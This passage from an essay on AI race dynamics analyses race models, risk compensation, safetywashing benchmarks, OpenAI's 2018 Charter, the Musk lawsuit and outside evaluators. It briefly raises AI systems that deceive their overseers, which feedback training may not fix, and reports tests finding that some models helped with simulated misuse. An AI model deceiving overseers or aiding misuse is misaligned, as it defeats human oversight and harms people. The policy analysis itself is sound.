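With one change, the 2013 race model can be used to calculate how much spillover would cancel the benefit of a shared safety technique, a question Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider. In the original model, each unit of safety, *s*, lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose a new technique shrinks that reduction to a fraction of a unit, *a*, so that the score becomes *c* − *as*.

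With two teams and public information, a follower that trails by Δ can now win only if its safety is below s − Δ/a. It prefers to undercut the leader if:

s − Δ/a > (1 − e)s

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/(ae), up to the maximum of 1. Halving *a* doubles the leader's safety, but if publishing the technique also helps the follower catch up and halves the lead, the two effects cancel. In general, publishing reduces the risk only if the fraction of the lead that remains is larger than *a*.

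The results also depend on who has the technique. The table assumes an enmity of 0.5 and a technique that halves the cost of safety.

| Who can use the technique | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Both teams | 0.10 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both teams, and half the lead is lost | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Only the follower | 0.10 | 0.13 | 87% |
| Only the leader | 0.10 | 1 | 0% |

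The last row fits poorly with Bostrom's view. A leader that keeps the technique secret can be completely safe and still finish first. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and it prefers a perfectly safe rival's victory, which is worth 0.5 to it. For the leader, a secret safety technique therefore works like a larger lead. But a follower that keeps such a technique secret makes the race more dangerous, because it can threaten the leader at less risk to itself.

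So in this model, a laboratory that is behind should share its safety techniques, at least with the leader, and so should a university that isn't racing, but the front-runner has a reason not to. In practice, developers can't be sure who will finish first, and every laboratory has a motive to believe that it is both ahead and responsible. Sharing its techniques helps protect against the consequences if that belief is wrong.

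Training from human feedback doesn't fit neatly into the table. Customers preferred models trained with it, so the kind of safety it provides gave developers a commercial advantage, and no competitor would want to skip it. This makes it the kind of technique that a careless winner of the race would be most likely to adopt. But the technique competitors adopted makes systems helpful and polite, and it may do little about a system that deceives its overseers. Precautions against deception could be just as expensive as before, while the more profitable product draws new competitors into the race.

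A leader can also share discoveries on the condition that a laggard shows restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses by breaking it. Publication can't enforce the pact, because the laggard gets the discoveries whether or not it complies.

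### When safer systems invite more risk

Even a technique that reveals nothing about capabilities could make matters worse if developers respond by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) suggests that training from human feedback may be an example in AI, because it makes models more reliable and so may make laboratories comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

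Trammell shows that this can happen with a single laboratory and no race. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth nothing to the laboratory. Otherwise it receives *C* plus a constant, *k*, which represents the value of life without AI. It therefore maximises:

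(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if *S* is smaller than *k*. Setting *k* at 1 gives these results:

| Safety work | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit on capability | Same, if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

In the first row, AI is so dangerous that the laboratory doesn't deploy any. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which introduces a risk. If the laboratory can always gain by deploying something more powerful, further safety work never reduces that risk. If there is a limit to what it can gain, further safety work eventually does.

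Aeroplanes followed the second pattern. If they crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, there would be fewer crashes because hardly anybody would fly. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, airlines had little to gain from recklessness, and further improvements made each flight much safer. Racing drivers, however, can nearly always gain by going a little faster, and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American racing series. Trammell doesn't claim to know whether AI is more like aviation or motor racing, but a laboratory that hopes to build superintelligence probably thinks it still has a great deal to gain from taking risks.

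Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add a rival in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Two states compete for a decisive advantage, and each can wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back while one is behind. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard does. Below 17%, both always use the most powerful version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, but a much larger cut would make it less likely.

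Making a dangerous technology safer is more likely to reduce the total risk when rivals are bitter, because they are willing to deploy it anyway. Between milder rivals, who would otherwise have been cautious, a small safety improvement is more likely to increase it. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* describes another exception. Companies can't use a safety improvement to take on more risk if they already operate so close to the limits of performance that going further would be prohibitively expensive.

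Risk compensation is an objection to small safety improvements in general, including those developed in secret. Publishing a technique makes the problem worse by giving more developers a reason to deploy. But it also helps outsiders find the technique's flaws, which matters if a laboratory is taking extra risks because it overestimates the technique.

### Telling safety work from capability work

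Bostrom's proviso about spillover is useful only if people can recognise safety work that has little of it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of progress on safety, with their scores on tests of general ability. They found that many of the safety benchmarks mostly measured ability. A laboratory could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

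TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks whose scores closely tracked general ability, yet researchers still use it as evidence for safety methods. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites an 18-point gain on it as proof that a technique for adjusting a model's internal activity makes AI safer. The score alone can't show that the technique has little spillover, because a more truthful model is also a better product. The technique may well make AI safer, though, and making an existing model more truthful is different from training a bigger one.

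The distinction still has some use despite the overlap. Ren and colleagues also found safety benchmarks on which more capable models did no better, or did worse. Laboratories are unlikely to solve those problems by accident while pursuing profit, so Bostrom would have more reason to approve of publishing work on them. However, a benchmark measures how today's models perform, so it can't settle Soares's worry about ideas whose uses might not appear for a decade.

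### Sharing tests and tools

AI laboratories have begun to share ways of testing systems as well as ways of training them. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. For instance, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. This is close to what Bostrom wanted from outsiders, since a competitor has no reason to be optimistic about a rival's system. A competitor may have a reason to be harsh, but each company could answer the other's criticism in public.

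Such an exchange reveals little about how to build a model, but it does reveal weaknesses that the developer can fix and a malicious user might exploit. Publishing the tests themselves also lets developers train their models to pass them without making the models any safer in other situations.

Tools for looking inside a model are harder to separate from the model. François and colleagues praise Gemma Scope, a set of programs that Google DeepMind released in 2024. The programs break down the internal activity of Google's Gemma models into features that a person may be able to interpret. Outsiders can use them because Google had already published Gemma's weights. If a company releases a similar tool but keeps its weights private, outsiders can read about the method but can't check the findings. The most useful version of this safety work therefore depends on another kind of openness, publishing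 the weights, and Bostrom's proviso warned about this spillover.

Some safety measurements require only the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which a company could provide without releasing the weights. François and colleagues note that some commercial services don't provide even these probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate standard measures of how well the services detect harmful content.

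François and colleagues report on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 experts in San Francisco, funded by Mozilla and Columbia University. They conclude that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny and through tools that anyone can adapt to local needs. This conclusion was not a surprise, because the organisers had already declared in an open letter that openness was "an antidote not a poison", and the meeting did not test it against a closed alternative. The complaints of people who build products on open models are more informative. Safety tools often duplicate one another or don't work together, which makes them harder to use. Shared standards would make this easier, and a developer could adopt them without learning anything about how to build a stronger model.

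## Goals and governance: OpenAI's 2018 Charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter explaining what it was trying to achieve, what it expected to share, and when it would stop competing. Early strategists found this kind of openness, about goals, plans and governance, easier to support than openness about research, partly because a competitor can't build anything from a mission statement.

### Why stated goals might slow a race

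Bostrom expected openness about goals to favour projects with widely shared aims and to reduce corner-cutting among rivals who would benefit even if another project won. He proposed shared ownership and also suggested that developers endorse principles committing them to build advanced AI only for the common good.

In the 2013 race model, a believable promise to share the gains can make disaster less likely. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2. If it convinces the follower that everyone will share the gains, and the follower's enmity drops to 0.25, the leader can double its safety to 0.4, which reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. The promise has no effect if the follower doesn't believe it. Published goals also don't reliably favour the projects with the best aims, because a developer that secretly wants a monopoly can publish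 the same admirable goals as everyone else.

At the Asilomar conference in January 2017, where Bostrom presented his slides, researchers endorsed a principle of the kind he had in mind. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, on avoiding races, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." The principle doesn't define cooperation or name the standards.

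That August, Conn (2017) collected reactions to the principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be difficult to police and would depend on people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected problems with countries and companies that had an interest in secrecy. Conn asked how research teams could check one another's safety work without revealing trade secrets.

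The psychologist Joshua Greene told her that cutting corners was simply selfish, since the only reason to race at the expense of safety is to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. This overlooks the motive that had worried Hoffman. A developer that wants nothing for itself may still hurry because it believes a less careful rival will otherwise win. Such a developer could race even if it sincerely endorsed the Asilomar principle.

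### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI defines AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

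The Charter treats different kinds of openness differently:

| What OpenAI might share | Its position in the Charter |
|---|---|
| AI research in general | It publishes most of this now, but expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns |
| Safety, policy and standards research | Sharing this will become more important |
| Source code, data and trained models | No separate position |
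| Capability information | No position |
| The benefits of AGI | Everyone should have them |

The Charter's position on publishing is close to Bostrom's advice to publish science early, withhold it later and share safety techniques throughout. It also made public the view Sutskever had expressed privately in 2016. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, so an outsider could fairly object if it withheld research for profit.

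The Charter's clause on publishing is mostly a forecast. OpenAI "expects" to publish less and thinks sharing safety research will matter more, which commits it to very little. Its firmest commitment on openness is to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to drive "the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". Other laboratories can't adopt a method they know nothing about, so this implies OpenAI will share at least some safety techniques. OpenAI doesn't say what it will do when a safety paper would also help its competitors build stronger systems.

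The table also shows how much the Charter left undecided, as OpenAI found ten months later when it had to choose which parts of GPT-2 to release.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's most unusual commitment is that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions.

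Such a promise could reduce risk far more than publishing a few safety papers. Suppose three teams in the 2013 model have capabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, with an enmity of 0.5. The leader is ahead by only 0.05, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.40, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Help from the second team could widen the lead further. However, the leader has to believe the promise when it chooses its precautions, because it will still choose 0.1 if it expects the second team to keep racing.

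Another part of the Charter works against this promise by saying that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI therefore planned to compete hard until the final stage and then, perhaps, withdraw. This plan does not address Hoffman's complaint that OpenAI's presence near the front made it riskier for DeepMind to slow down before that stage.

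### What the promise leaves undefined

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. In practice, OpenAI would have to decide, when answering no would let it keep competing for an enormous prize. Its staff could honestly but mistakenly conclude that the rival didn't qualify.

The trigger is also hard to apply because forecasters can look at the same evidence and disagree widely about the chance of AGI within two years. The promise covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so it has no effect if OpenAI believes it is level or ahead. If two laboratories made the same promise, each might wait for the other to step aside.

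OpenAI would also need information that the Charter doesn't call for anyone to share. It can't know that a rival is two years from AGI unless the rival discloses its capabilities, which a front-runner may prefer to hide. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described a similar problem to Congress on 18 April. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he complained that nobody knew how fast self-driving cars were improving, because their makers kept performance figures secret as proprietary data. He wanted the government to measure AI progress itself, and suggested that the standards agency NIST do it.

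OpenAI also does not specify what assistance means. It could lend the other project its researchers or computers, or hand over its code and trained models. The code and models would be hard to take back if OpenAI had misjudged the project.

Clark attached the whole Charter to his testimony. He hoped it would become more normal for companies to commit publicly to high standards, and argued that norms the field had already accepted could become templates for law. This is a reasonable case for publishing even a vague promise. Employees and journalists can quote it back to the company, and legislators can make it more precise. But the Charter gave nobody outside OpenAI the power to enforce it, and set no procedure for changing it.

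### How the goals changed

American non-profits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it was building AI as part of a larger community and wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It removed this sentence in 2018, the year of the Charter.

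The first version did not strictly contradict what OpenAI's leaders were telling one another. They had agreed that the company need not always share its science, while the tax return concerned plans and capabilities. But the intention to become less open was itself a plan, and donors and recruits would have wanted to know about it.

In 2021 OpenAI replaced its aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" with developing and deploying that technology itself. Until 2023 it described its goal as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, although it had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken investment from Microsoft. In 2024 it shortened the whole description to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

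OpenAI had said in the Charter that it expected to need substantial resources, so raising money was not in itself a contradiction. The greater change was in who controlled the company. OpenAI restructured so that its non-profit board no longer had sole control over the for-profit arm (Fortune, 2026). In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, opponents of the restructuring had quoted a founding email in which Altman proposed a structure where "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". OpenAI says the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is stronger than before, and has called it "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The foundation can do a great deal of good with those resources, but they don't give it the authority to stop a product or a training run.

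In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) gives a new list: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Much as he did in 2015, he argues that power over AI should be decentralised among people, but he now proposes to achieve this through cheap, easy-to-use systems and democratic decisions about AI. He doesn't mention publishing research. He calls OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to release systems gradually.

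The promise to stop competing is also missing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor, which may be right. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August, even though its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore could not tell whether the old promise still applied.

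In the same post, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain why the new principles omit the best-known commitment in the old ones. OpenAI has been much more open about its current goals than about what happened to the earlier ones.

### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 to hold it to its founding promises. He had given the company about $38 million, and he claimed to have done so on the conditions that it would be open source and remain a non-profit. If he was right, his gift might have created a charitable trust, which legally binds the recipient to use the money for an agreed purpose. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to open-source its large language models.

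OpenAI denied that any formal founding agreement existed. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's money came with no conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The company also argued that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control.

Musk was poorly placed to enforce a promise of openness, because he had privately agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and by the time he sued he owned a competitor, xAI. According to the March 2025 ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), his lawyers told the court that he had founded xAI to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI".

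In that ruling Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but said whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear but strong enough for a trial, which began in late April.

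On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jurors decided he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict.

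Under the verdict form, jurors were to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. OpenAI therefore won the trial without a ruling on whether it had promised to be open source, whether such a promise was binding, or whether the company had broken it.

The time limit for suing makes promises about openness especially hard to enforce, because companies often abandon them gradually. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, took on investors that year, and signed a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitments to open source and safety after the 2023 deal, but the jury thought Musk had known enough to sue before August 2021. A donor who trusts a company during the early steps may lose the right to sue over the later ones.

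Even a victory for Musk would not have given the public a right to enforce the Charter, because the court would have been enforcing a donor's conditions, based on conversations around the founding. Musk's lawyers had tried to add California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, as a fellow plaintiff. By March 2025 he had not responded, so they had listed him as a defendant.

Musk's claims about competition and false advertising were still open in August 2026. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the trust claims so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. DW reported that after the verdict the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio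 de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a separate suit by Musk's companies accuses OpenAI of monopolistic behaviour over chatbots, and a Texas court plans to try it in March 2027.

### What makes a promise credible

If courts rarely enforce such promises, companies need other reasons to keep them. Three OpenAI researchers looked for some the year after the Charter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the possibility that many companies would like to be careful but fear losing to others who are not. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

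- Companies trust one another.
- Everyone gains a lot if all of them are careful.
- A careful company loses little if a rival cheats.
- A cheat gains little.
- Everyone loses heavily if all of them cut corners.

A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how these factors fit together. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
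|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is then worth 10p on average, and cutting corners is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so the company does better by being careful if *p* is above two-thirds. Changing any one of the four values by two points in favor of being careful lowers that threshold to one-half. For example, a careful company might lose less to a rival that cuts corners, which would raise the 0 to 2. But if cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 10 or more, the company won't do better by being careful unless it is certain that the rival will be careful, if at all.

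Statements of goals mainly affect the first two factors, since they may persuade rivals that a company is trustworthy and will share the gains. The promise to stop competing goes further. It reduces what a careful front-runner stands to lose, because OpenAI will not overtake it if it pauses to test its system. But OpenAI asked for no similar promise in return, so the Charter did nothing to protect OpenAI when it was the careful one.

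Customers are unlikely to enforce these commitments. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they won't pay more for the careful one's product, and a developer may gain nothing by keeping its commitments.

Askell and colleagues also question whether the race has an end. AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as firms do in many industries. OpenAI's promise would then be difficult to apply, since no project would ever clearly be about to win. They add that being first may be worth less than people assume, because later entrants can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes.

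Askell and colleagues also warn against too much cynicism. Their analysis often treats companies as caring only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they think that treating companies this way can make it true. A rival that dismisses every public commitment as marketing will see no reason to be careful, even when the commitment is sincere. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell sincere commitments from empty ones. One of the four strategies the paper recommends is to open more of AI development to appropriate oversight.

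### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept in September 2026 could provide some of this oversight by checking statements about plans and governance. They could see whether a company had run the safety tests it described, whether a promised pause had happened, and whether managers had overruled their own safety staff. They could also compare a company's public reasons for withholding research with the reasons its managers gave in private. An outsider with that kind of access to OpenAI in 2016 would have known that its leaders already expected to share less.

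This would also partly answer Conn's question about trade secrets, because an evaluator can confirm a fact about one company without showing its rivals the underlying work. In the numerical example, quick and reliable reports would give each company better grounds for trust. They would also reduce what a careful company could lose, since it would find out sooner that a rival was cheating. However, the arrangement has its own spillover risk, because evaluators who understand a system well enough to judge it will learn technical details, and some may later work for a competitor.

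The worth of an outside evaluation depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which meetings and systems they can see, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. If the company controls all of this, their approval will be little better as evidence than its own press releases. Even a fully independent evaluator would have to make some judgements. They could estimate how close a project was to AGI, but to decide whether it was "value-aligned" they would have to decide whose values count.

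Evaluators also cannot make a company keep its word. If a rival met every condition in the Charter and OpenAI kept competing with it, an evaluator could say so publicly, but any response would have to come from governments, employees or customers.
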